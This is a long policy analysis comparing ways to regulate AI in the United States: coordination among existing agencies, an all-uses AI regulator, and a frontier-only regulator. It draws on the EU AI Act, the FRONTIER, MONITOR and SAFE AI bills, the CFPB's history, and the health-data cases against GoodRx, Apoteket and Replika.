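Freeman and Rossi's main example is car regulation. In 2009 carmakers faced fuel economy standards from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and separate greenhouse gas standards from the EPA and California. The two federal agencies worked under different laws. A carmaker could pay a fine instead of meeting the fuel standard, but the Clean Air Act gave the EPA no power to accept fines in place of compliance. At President Obama's urging, the agencies' staff formed joint technical teams, often met daily, and settled on one set of tests and reports. The agencies also gave small manufacturers a temporary alternative to paying fines. California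 agreed to treat compliance with the 2010 federal rule as compliance with its own.

The joint rule drew only on powers the agencies already had, including the EPA's authority over greenhouse gases, which the Supreme Court had confirmed in 2007. The result was not permanent, since Congress cut the fuel economy fines to zero in 2025 and the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026. These changes took a statute and a full rulemaking, and they came more than 15 years after the joint rule. By contrast, the EEOC removed its AI hiring guidance in January 2025, the month the new president took office.

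### Lead agencies and cooperation forums

Naming a lead agency is the most direct answer to an assignment gap, but the lead has to be able to make the others cooperate. In 2005 Congress told the Department of Energy to coordinate federal permits for power lines, which often need approval from several agencies. Nine agencies signed a memorandum in 2006 that made the department the lead, but it had little effect, and companies still went from one agency to the next. In 2009 the agencies signed another, with different leads, firm timelines and a single shared record. In 2023 they signed a third, which made the Department of Energy the lead again.

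The closest precedent for governing AI through existing agencies is the 1986 framework for biotechnology. The White House decided that genetic engineering needed no new law and divided its products among the FDA, the EPA and the Department of Agriculture by use, so a corn plant engineered to kill insects could involve all three. Issues in Science and Technology's *Racing to Be First to Be Second* describes the result as a decentralized process in which agencies coordinate voluntarily.

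Forty years later, NSCEB (2026), a commission that Congress created to study biotechnology and national security, finds both gaps and duplication in regulation. Developers overwhelmingly support regulating products by their use, but the first challenge they raise in NSCEB's *Simplify Regulation for American Biotechnology Companies* is uncertainty about which agency is responsible.

The gaps come from the old statutes. The Department of Agriculture's rules for engineered crops rested on its power over plant pests. The rules covered early engineered crops because these usually contained DNA from a bacterium that causes plant disease. Companies then found other ways to insert genes, and in 2011 the department concluded that it could not regulate a lawn grass engineered to survive weedkiller. Seed World describes a 2014 letter in which scientists warned that more and more crops were falling outside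 the rules. The department rewrote the rules in 2020, but a federal court threw out the new version in 2024.

This is much like the scope gap around HIPAA, and decades of coordination did not close it. The gap may have done little damage, since there is little evidence that the exempt crops hurt anyone. The framework also lost some of its central direction. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Creating Clear Regulatory Pathways for Biotechnology*, the White House science office once had the authority and resources to convene the agencies. The center warns that coordinating bodies without a budget, senior attention or clear power to settle disputes tend to end up just holding meetings.

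Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum has staff and a published work plan, but it can't give its members orders. The competition, data protection and communications regulators founded it in 2020, and the financial regulator joined in 2021. In April 2024 it began a one-year pilot in which companies could get a single informal answer to AI questions that involved several regulators.

Two of its members also worked together on Google's plan to make its Chrome browser block the cookies that track people from site to site. Less tracking would help privacy, but the competition regulator feared that advertisers would become more dependent on Google. It consulted the data protection regulator and in 2022 accepted legally binding commitments from Google that took account of both concerns. It released Google from them in 2025, after Google abandoned the plan.

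The British forum has an easier job than an American version would. British data protection law covers almost any organization that handles personal data, so one of the forum's members already has authority over period trackers, and the forum mostly has to sort out overlaps. An American version would also have to deal with companies that none of its members could regulate.

### A council that can assign responsibility

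The Financial Stability Oversight Council can put a large financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision, a power known as designation. Agencies can't give themselves this power by agreement. A company facing designation can ask for a hearing first and can challenge the decision in court.

The Council used this power on four companies. It designated the insurers AIG and Prudential and General Electric's finance arm in 2013, and the insurer MetLife in 2014. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge canceled its designation, partly because the Council had not considered what supervision would cost the company. General Electric's finance arm sold much of its business, and the Council released it that year. The Council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018.

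General Electric's case is evidence that designation can work, because the company became less of a danger to others. But the Council used the power on few firms, it was vulnerable in court, and it works only if the Council's members want to use it. The Council has less power when agencies disagree about jurisdiction. Freeman and Rossi describe it as an arbiter for such disputes, but its recommendations on them are not binding under the Dodd-Frank Act.

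The Financial Stability Oversight Council could place an insurer under Federal Reserve supervision because the Federal Reserve already supervised banks and the companies that owned them. No federal agency supervises frontier AI developers, so Congress would have to create or choose one before a similar council for AI could assign a developer to it.

### Which gaps agreements can close

The common view that a memorandum can't create authority an agency lacks holds up well. Neither the hospital trackers nor the engineered grass came under a regulator through cooperation. The related claim that a memorandum can close attention and assignment gaps is too generous, because it assumes the agencies want to act. Cooperation can also help with powers gaps, which is often overlooked.

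| Gap | What agencies can do by agreement | What takes a new law |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment gap | Name the agency that must act | A duty that outlasts the people who signed |
| Attention gap | Share evidence, staff and costs | A deadline, or a duty to explain inaction |
| Powers gap | Bring in a partner with stronger tools | New penalties or powers to test products |
| Scope gap | Nothing, unless a partner's statute reaches the firm | Authority over the firm |

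In the FTC's case against Hims, for example, the partners are the seven states that have added claims under their own laws.

Agreements can also make responsibility less clear. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, argues that statutes requiring agencies to coordinate may blur the agencies' accountability to the president. If three agencies share a decision about chatbots, each can blame the others for a bad result, which recreates the assignment gap the agreement was meant to close. Camacho and Glicksman treat overlap and coordination as separate choices for this sort of reason. Congress can give two agencies the same authority without requiring them to decide together.

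### Hub and spoke

The *hub-and-spoke* proposal addresses a shortage of technical skill. The FDA, the EEOC and the agency that oversees Medicare plans would each need people who can test AI models, and they would compete for the same few experts. Under the proposal a central technical body, the hub, would employ those people and serve the sectoral regulators, the spokes:

1. The hub gets access to a model or an AI product.
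2. It tests the product, for example for dangerous abilities or for bias against older applicants.
3. It gives the results to the regulators concerned and lends them experts.
4. Each regulator decides what to do under its own law.

Google recommended this model to the Commerce Department in 2023 as an alternative to a separate AI department. It suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement and technical standards, as the hub.

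The approach would help most where a regulator has authority and wants to use it but can't judge the technology. Medicare officials could learn how often an insurer's tool contradicts doctors, which patients' families have spent years trying to establish in court. It would do little about bias in hiring while the EEOC is closing disparate impact complaints. It would do even less about a model that can hack, because even if the hub found the danger, no regulator could order the developer to hold the model back.

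The closest thing to a coordinating hub today is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, made it the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, and focused it on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let it test models before and after release. The center can publish its findings and advise other agencies, but it can't fine a developer or stop a release. The task force it set up in 2024 included mainly defense, energy and homeland security agencies, so it is better placed to coordinate work on national security than on hiring or health insurance.

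### The White House plan of March 2026

In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House plans to leave AI to existing agencies because of their "subject matter expertise." On state laws, it argues that one light national standard would serve American competitiveness better than "fifty discordant ones," and that AI development is inherently interstate and has consequences for foreign policy and national security.

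The framework is a list of recommendations with no legal force. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) traces it to a December 2025 executive order, which followed at least two failed attempts in Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove one such ban from a budget bill.

States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers. They would lose the power to regulate AI development, to burden unduly the use of AI for anything that is lawful without it, or to penalize developers when somebody else uses a model to break the law. The wording is broad, so its effect on the laws described earlier is partly guesswork:

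| State action | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Washington's My Health My Data Act | Survives, because it covers health data whatever the technology |
| Consumer protection suits against chatbot companies | Mostly survive, except claims that blame the developer for a user's crime |
| New York's and California's rules for companion chatbots | Unclear for adults, since friendly conversation is lawful without AI; safer for minors |
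| California's law on frontier developers | Falls, because it regulates AI development |

The complaint about inconsistent state laws has some basis. By March 2026, four states had passed laws on AI in employment with four different legal standards, according to the National Law Review. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, while Texas requires proof of intent. Local enforcement can be weak too. The New York City department that enforces a law on AI hiring tools received two complaints in two years. State auditors then checked 32 employers' websites and found at least 17 possible violations that the department had missed.

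These are arguments for a good national standard, and critics doubt that the White House plan would provide one. CSET thinks the administration would prefer that Congress bar states from regulating AI development and not regulate it federally either. States then couldn't fill the gap in federal coverage of frontier models. McGuireWoods' *White House Releases AI Legislative Recommendations* objects that the framework includes no penalties or oversight structure and doesn't address how existing agencies should coordinate enforcement. This is a serious omission because the plan depends on those agencies. The White House could have proposed a lead agency or a duty to explain inaction without creating a new regulator.

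Congress had not enacted the plan as of early December 2026. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had helped defeat an earlier ban on state AI laws, published a rival draft two days before the framework came out. Her draft would override state laws only where they conflict with its own protections, and would impose a duty of care on developers. Several other bills would create a new federal regulator.

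The FTC, one of the existing regulators the plan would rely on, has changed what it is willing to do. In July 2026 it proposed to treat "ideologically motivated distortions" in AI outputs as deceptive, according to Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*. Free Press, a campaign group that opposes the proposal, fears the FTC could use it against companies that correct their models for bias. A month later the FTC gave up disparate impact claims.

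The August policy expressly leaves state laws in place, so Illinois can still act against a biased hiring tool that the FTC and the EEOC ignore. It is uncertain whether Illinois could do so under the White House plan, which would protect activity that is lawful without AI. CSET asks whether that protection would extend to automated decisions in employment and health care, and the plan does not specify.

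## A single AI regulator across sectors

Agencies can't apply a law to a company it doesn't cover, however well they cooperate. A new regulator could oversee such companies if Congress gave it authority that did not depend on a company's industry. People who call for "an AI regulator" tend to mean one of two things. An *all-uses regulator* would oversee AI wherever it is used, including in résumé screening, claim denials and chatbots. A *frontier-only regulator* would oversee the developers of the most capable general-purpose models and leave the products that other companies build on those models to existing agencies.

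The European Union's AI law covers all uses, but many bodies enforce it. The main bills in Congress would create a regulator only for frontier AI, although in March 2026 the White House opposed any new federal AI rulemaking body.

### How the EU divides enforcement

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few practices, such as manipulating people in ways likely to cause them significant harm. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or prices health insurance. Chatbots must tell people that they are talking to a machine. General-purpose models have separate requirements, and most other uses of AI have no new ones.

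The law covers every sector, but the EU left much of the enforcement with sectoral regulators:

| What the AI is | Who enforces the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| Part of a product with its own EU safety law, such as a medical device | Usually the national regulator for that product |
| A high-risk system that a bank or insurer uses in its financial services | Usually the national financial regulator |
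| A high-risk system for the police or border control | Usually the national data protection authority |
| Most other systems | Whichever authority the country names |

Spain used this freedom to set up a new AI agency, while Ireland named 15 existing bodies. When one company makes both a general-purpose model and the product built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office supervises the product too, with exceptions such as medical devices.

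The AI Office has powers over developers that no American agency has. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that the law treats as posing a systemic risk must test them for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk.

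National enforcement has started slowly. Each country was supposed to name its authorities by August 2, 2025, but in March 2026 only about eight of the 27 had named the single point of contact that the law requires. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the technical standards they depend on weren't ready. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone those duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. People applying for jobs or credit will therefore get the law's main protections more than three years after its adoption.

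The delay is partly a result of covering all uses of AI. The AI Office could start with a few dozen model developers, while national authorities have to work out what careful risk management means for a crane, a credit score and an exam-grading program.

### Four American proposals

Three frontier AI bills were in front of Congress in early December 2026, along with a framework from a senior senator:

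- Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan has since released a revised version, without Obernolte as a formal partner.
- Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3.
- Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, have a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.
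- Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles in October. They are not yet a bill.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each of the three bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

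| | Who must comply | Which harms | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (July text) | Catastrophic risks | Audits, outside verifiers, orders to suspend a model |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Dangers from frontier development | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier developers | Serious dangers to the public, infrastructure and national security; unintended acts against third parties | Government testers inside companies, binding standards, limits on the pace of development, liability |
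| Cantwell framework | Developers of AI that could cause catastrophic harm, plus some makers or users of consequential AI | Catastrophic risks, with separate principles for children and workers | Federal standards and an independent audit before release |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed published text. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes the July version, which sorts developers into tiers. Anyone who trains a model above a computing threshold must publish a report on the model's abilities and risks and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A developer that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and earned more than $50 million, must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. A developer that has spent $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion must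 also retain an independent verification organization, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses, to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

A verifier that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on fresh evidence. The developer could challenge the order in court. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million per day. Other violations could cost up to $1 million per day each, compared with the $53,088 per violation that a health app risks under the FTC's breach rule.

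These powers are far stronger for a first violation than those the FTC has under Section 5. But the July bill would not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. It defines adequate precautions as those that make the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected that companies with a strong incentive to release risky models would do this weighing themselves. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, was much more favorable and noted that states would generally keep their authority over how people deploy and use AI.

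The July version would also have barred states from adding new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance as written, because it contained similar language. Trahan's revision would no longer override stronger state laws, but it still sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three bills.

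MONITOR would instead require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent verifiers evaluating the models. Hashim and colleagues see this as formalizing what the administration already does. The White House AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, so the administration's practice has shifted somewhat since its March framework.

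Under the SAFE AI Act, government staff would test models inside the companies before any internal or external use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which now tests models only by agreement, could require developers to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as enough authority to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other provisions would take effect after 18 months. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would be "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

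Cantwell would have NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, write standards, and would keep covered models off the market until an independent audit confirmed that they met those standards. The framework, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), lists the risks of cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of human control, and agents that escape from test environments. It is the only one of the four proposals that also has principles for children, workers and human oversight of consequential decisions.

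### GoodRx and therapy chatbots under these proposals

None of the four would have applied to GoodRx, which trained no frontier model and caused its privacy harm by sending people's prescriptions to Facebook through ordinary tracking code. Even the broadest reading of "catastrophic risk" doesn't cover a leaked drug name. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) limits the term to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make a weapon, acting on its own in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

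A therapy chatbot is a closer case because it may well run on a frontier model. Suppose a startup pays OpenAI for access to a model, gives it a name and a few instructions, and sells it to people with depression. The startup isn't a frontier developer, so the FRONTIER Act puts no duties on it. If the startup instead downloaded a very large open model and trained it further, it could arguably be a frontier developer, since the July text counts the original training along with later changes. Even then, it would have to do little more than publish a report on the model and notify the government of critical incidents.

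OpenAI would be covered, but not clearly for harms such as suicide. If ChatGPT contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, the deaths would not come from a single incident, and encouraging a suicide doesn't clearly fit any of the three kinds of conduct. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, pointed out that the Great American AI Act draft did not require a single incident. That left more room to add deaths together. But Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* quotes a policy counsel at Public Citizen, a consumer group, who said that draft did nothing about AI companions or harm to young people's mental health.

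MONITOR's approval process could in principle include tests of how a model responds to a suicidal user. But Schiff's announcement, as carried by Targeted News Service, presents the bill as a check on the most dangerous AI development, and a regulator set up to look for bioweapons may not get to therapy. The SAFE AI Act's liability for acts against third parties seems a poor fit too, because the suicidal person is the chatbot's user. Cantwell's principle on protecting children is the most promising for a chatbot that teenagers confide in, but a principle doesn't establish which agency would have to enforce it.

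It would be unfair to call this a failure of the bills, because their sponsors wanted them to cover only the largest developers and most advanced models. Those models pose risks, such as hacking, that no federal agency now has authority to control. But what happened with health apps is not a reason to support a frontier-only regulator, which would address a different problem.

A regulator covering all uses of AI wouldn't obviously have caught GoodRx either, because hardly anyone would call a tracking pixel AI. Meta's advertising system does use AI, so the regulator might have questioned Meta, but GoodRx, the app that broke its promise, would have been outside its authority. A privacy law that covers everyone who holds personal data would reach GoodRx.

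### Swedish pharmacies and the Meta pixel

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in Sweden, covers nearly every organization that handles personal data and is stricter about health data, whoever has it. In August 2024 the Swedish privacy authority fined two pharmacy chains, Apoteket and Apohem, 37 million and 8 million kronor (about $3.6 million and $800,000) for sending customers' data to Meta through its tracking pixel. The companies had switched on an optional setting that sent Meta contact details, so it could match purchases to people. The purchases included self-tests and treatments for sexually transmitted diseases, but not prescription drugs.

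The companies' conduct was close to GoodRx's, but the legal question was much simpler. The authority penalized them for inadequate safeguards because they had turned on the setting without properly checking what it would send. It did not have to show that they had broken a promise or that customers had suffered substantial injury, and it could fine them for a first violation.

But the authority wasn't much faster than the FTC. Apoteket's transfers began in January 2020 and ended in April 2022, when the problem was discovered and the company reported it. The fine came 4.6 years after the transfers began and 2.3 years after the discovery. The medians for the FTC's seven health cases are 4.9 and 2.8 years.

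The penalties weren't much larger either. Apoteket paid more than twice as much as GoodRx but less than half as much as BetterHelp. The Swedish fine looks stiffer relative to the number of people affected. Apoteket paid roughly $4 per person for up to about 930,000 people, while BetterHelp paid about $1 for each email address it uploaded. The GDPR allows fines of up to 2% of worldwide revenue for this kind of security failure, so the authority could have fined Apoteket more. As in the American cases, the company that received the data, here Meta, paid nothing. Meta's main privacy regulator in the EU is Ireland's, not Sweden's.

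Two fines are a small sample, but they are decent evidence that a law covering every holder of health data removes the scope gap and the powers gap. They are weak evidence that it makes enforcement quick. The United States could expect such a law to bring more cases, e.g. against apps that make no privacy promises, but individual cases would not necessarily finish sooner.

Italy's data protection authority has also applied the same law to a companion chatbot. In February 2023 it ordered Replika, an American app that offers users an AI friend, to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined the developer, Luka, €5 million for lacking a legal basis for using the data and having no effective age checks. The authority could not have fined Luka for giving users bad advice if the company had followed the privacy rules, so its enforcement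 protected people from bad advice only indirectly. But the authority acted years before any American regulator took a companion chatbot to court.

### What happened to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the closest American precedent for combining several agencies' powers in one. Before 2010, seven federal agencies shared responsibility for protecting borrowers and bank account holders. Most of them focused mainly on keeping banks solvent, and fees that cheat customers can improve a bank's finances. In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress moved most of this work to the CFPB and let it write rules, examine large banks and many other lenders, and seek penalties for a first violation.

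For more than a decade, the CFPB worked about as its supporters had hoped, at least if they wanted an attentive regulator. It obtained roughly $20 billion in refunds and other relief for consumers. Banks complained that it went too far, which they had not said of its predecessors.

In February 2025 President Trump fired the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), Rohit Chopra, and the acting director who soon took over told staff to stop nearly all work. The agency dropped more than a dozen cases it had filed. In April it tried to fire about 1,500 of its 1,700 employees, but a federal judge blocked the firings. In May it withdrew a proposed rule that would have put many data brokers under the law on credit reports. In July Congress cut the cap on its funding almost in half. In late 2025 the administration argued that the CFPB couldn't lawfully draw its usual money from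 the Federal Reserve. A judge disagreed, and in January 2026 the agency requested $145 million. The full appeals court heard arguments about the firings the next month.

The statute that gives the CFPB its authority over banks and lenders remained fully in force during this time. Congress had closed the old gaps in scope, powers and assignment, but the president reopened an attention gap within a few weeks. The banking agencies had handed much of their consumer protection work to the CFPB, so they could not take it back.

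New York took up two cases that the CFPB had dropped. In May 2025, its attorney general sued Capital One over savings accounts that allegedly paid far less interest than customers had been led to expect, less than three months after the CFPB dropped its own case. In August, the same office sued the company behind Zelle, a payment service, over fraud, after the CFPB had abandoned a similar suit. A state can't examine a national bank the way the CFPB could, but New York could still sue because Dodd-Frank had not displaced state enforcement.

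### Objections to a single regulator

Critics often start with the difficulty of defining AI, and they are largely right if the regulator would cover all uses. The EU AI Act's definition depends on whether a system infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or other outputs. Lawyers can argue about whether that includes an old statistical formula for scoring loans. If it doesn't, a lender might go back to the formula, regardless of its effect on applicants. Definitions also become outdated. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how the EU scrambled to change its act, then still a draft, to deal with generative models.

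For most uses, it is better to regulate the decision, as credit law does, whether or not a lender used AI. A frontier-only regulator can't do that, because a model may be dangerous before anyone uses it. It can use computing power as a rough test, which is easy to measure but only a limited guide to what a model can do. The July FRONTIER text unnecessarily worsens this problem by letting the regulator raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, although developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. The EU handles this better by letting the Commission designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk.

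Another worry is that a single agency would lose what sectoral regulators know. An expert on language models may not know how a hospital discharges patients or why an insurer denies a claim, and merged agencies can take years to work well. This is a strong objection to moving the FDA's or Medicare's work into an AI department, but a weak one to the EU's arrangement, where the medical device regulator still handles medical devices, or to the American bills, which leave sectoral agencies alone. For frontier models, there isn't much sector expertise to lose. The people who understand those models mostly work for the developers, and the government has a better chance of hiring a few dozen of them into one office than into twenty.

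A new regulator also creates new boundaries. Congress exempted most car dealers from the CFPB's authority, even though car loans are among the largest debts many households have, and left existing regulators to examine smaller banks. Adding an AI regulator would likewise create an assignment gap. If the startup's therapy chatbot gives dangerous advice, the startup can blame the model, the developer can blame the startup's instructions, and a frontier regulator and the FDA can each say the other is responsible.

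Still, a boundary between regulators does less damage if their authority overlaps there. The July FRONTIER text rules out overlap for its most important power. It would make the Commerce Secretary's emergency order the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would understandably want that, since it saves them from contradictory orders. But if the secretary did nothing, nobody else in the federal government could step in on those grounds. The bill also includes very little about the office that would do the everyday work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that a single line among the definitions establishes it.

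Given the CFPB's history, the hardest objection to answer is that a single agency would be a single point of political failure. Presidents can now remove the heads of such agencies at will, so a frontier regulator could become inactive as quickly as the CFPB did. However, the existing agencies also answer to one president, and four of them retreated from disparate impact together, which weakens the usual argument that keeping power scattered is safer.

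Two other protections look better. One is to leave the states free to act, as all three bills now would, though few states could match a federal agency's ability to test a frontier model. The other is to change what happens when the regulator does nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a dangerous model stays in use if the Commerce Department does nothing. Under a licensing law like MONITOR, a new model can't be released if the regulator does nothing, so developers have a reason to want the office staffed and working. New drugs need FDA approval in the same way, and drug companies pay fees to fund the reviews.

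Licensing has weaknesses too. A president who wants fast releases could order quick approvals, and a developer with a good relationship with the White House might get them sooner than its rivals. Licensing also does nothing about models already released, or about dangerous use inside the company unless the law covers that too, as the SAFE AI Act would. But it makes neglect visible, because someone would have to sign the approval for a model that later helped shut down a hospital. The FTC ignored its breach rule for thirteen years without anyone having to sign anything.

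Licensing suits frontier models because few developers build them and some of the harm they could cause is permanent, but it would be a bad way to regulate 350,000 health apps.

### Three harms under three arrangements

The table assumes that each arrangement works roughly as its supporters intend and that the law does not otherwise change. "All-uses regulator" means one with the EU's AI rules but not its privacy law. The two are easy to confuse, and only the privacy law covers the GoodRx case.

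| | Coordination among existing agencies | All-uses AI regulator | Frontier-only regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health app that shares data with advertisers | Some help: states can add penalties to an FTC case, but Section 5 stays weak for a first violation | Almost none, because the harm rarely involves AI; a privacy law for every holder would do it | None |
| Therapy chatbot that gives dangerous advice | Could close the assignment gap by naming the FDA or the FTC, for as long as their leaders agree | The best fit on paper, but slow to start and likely to argue with the FDA over what counts as a medical device | Little, apart from any tests of the underlying model |
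| Frontier model that can hack | Voluntary testing only; no agency could stop a release | Could close the gap if it had powers over models like the AI Office's, though thousands of other uses would compete for its staff | Closes the scope and powers gaps; an attention gap remains possible, and licensing makes it harder to hide |
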